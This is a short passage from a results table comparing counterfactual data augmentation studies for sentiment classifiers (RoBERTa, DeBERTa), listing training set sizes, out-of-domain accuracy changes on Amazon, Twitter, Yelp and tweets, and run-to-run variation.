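| Augmented set larger | *NeuroCounterfactuals*, RoBERTa | 8,173 sentences | 16,679 sentences | Amazon +1.6, Twitter +3.3, Yelp −0.8 | 30 runs, 0.4–1.7 |
| Augmented set larger | Dixit and colleagues, DeBERTa | IMDb, about 25,000 reviews | IMDb and 1,700 revisions | Tweets +0.5, Yelp +1.3 | Variation under 0.5 |
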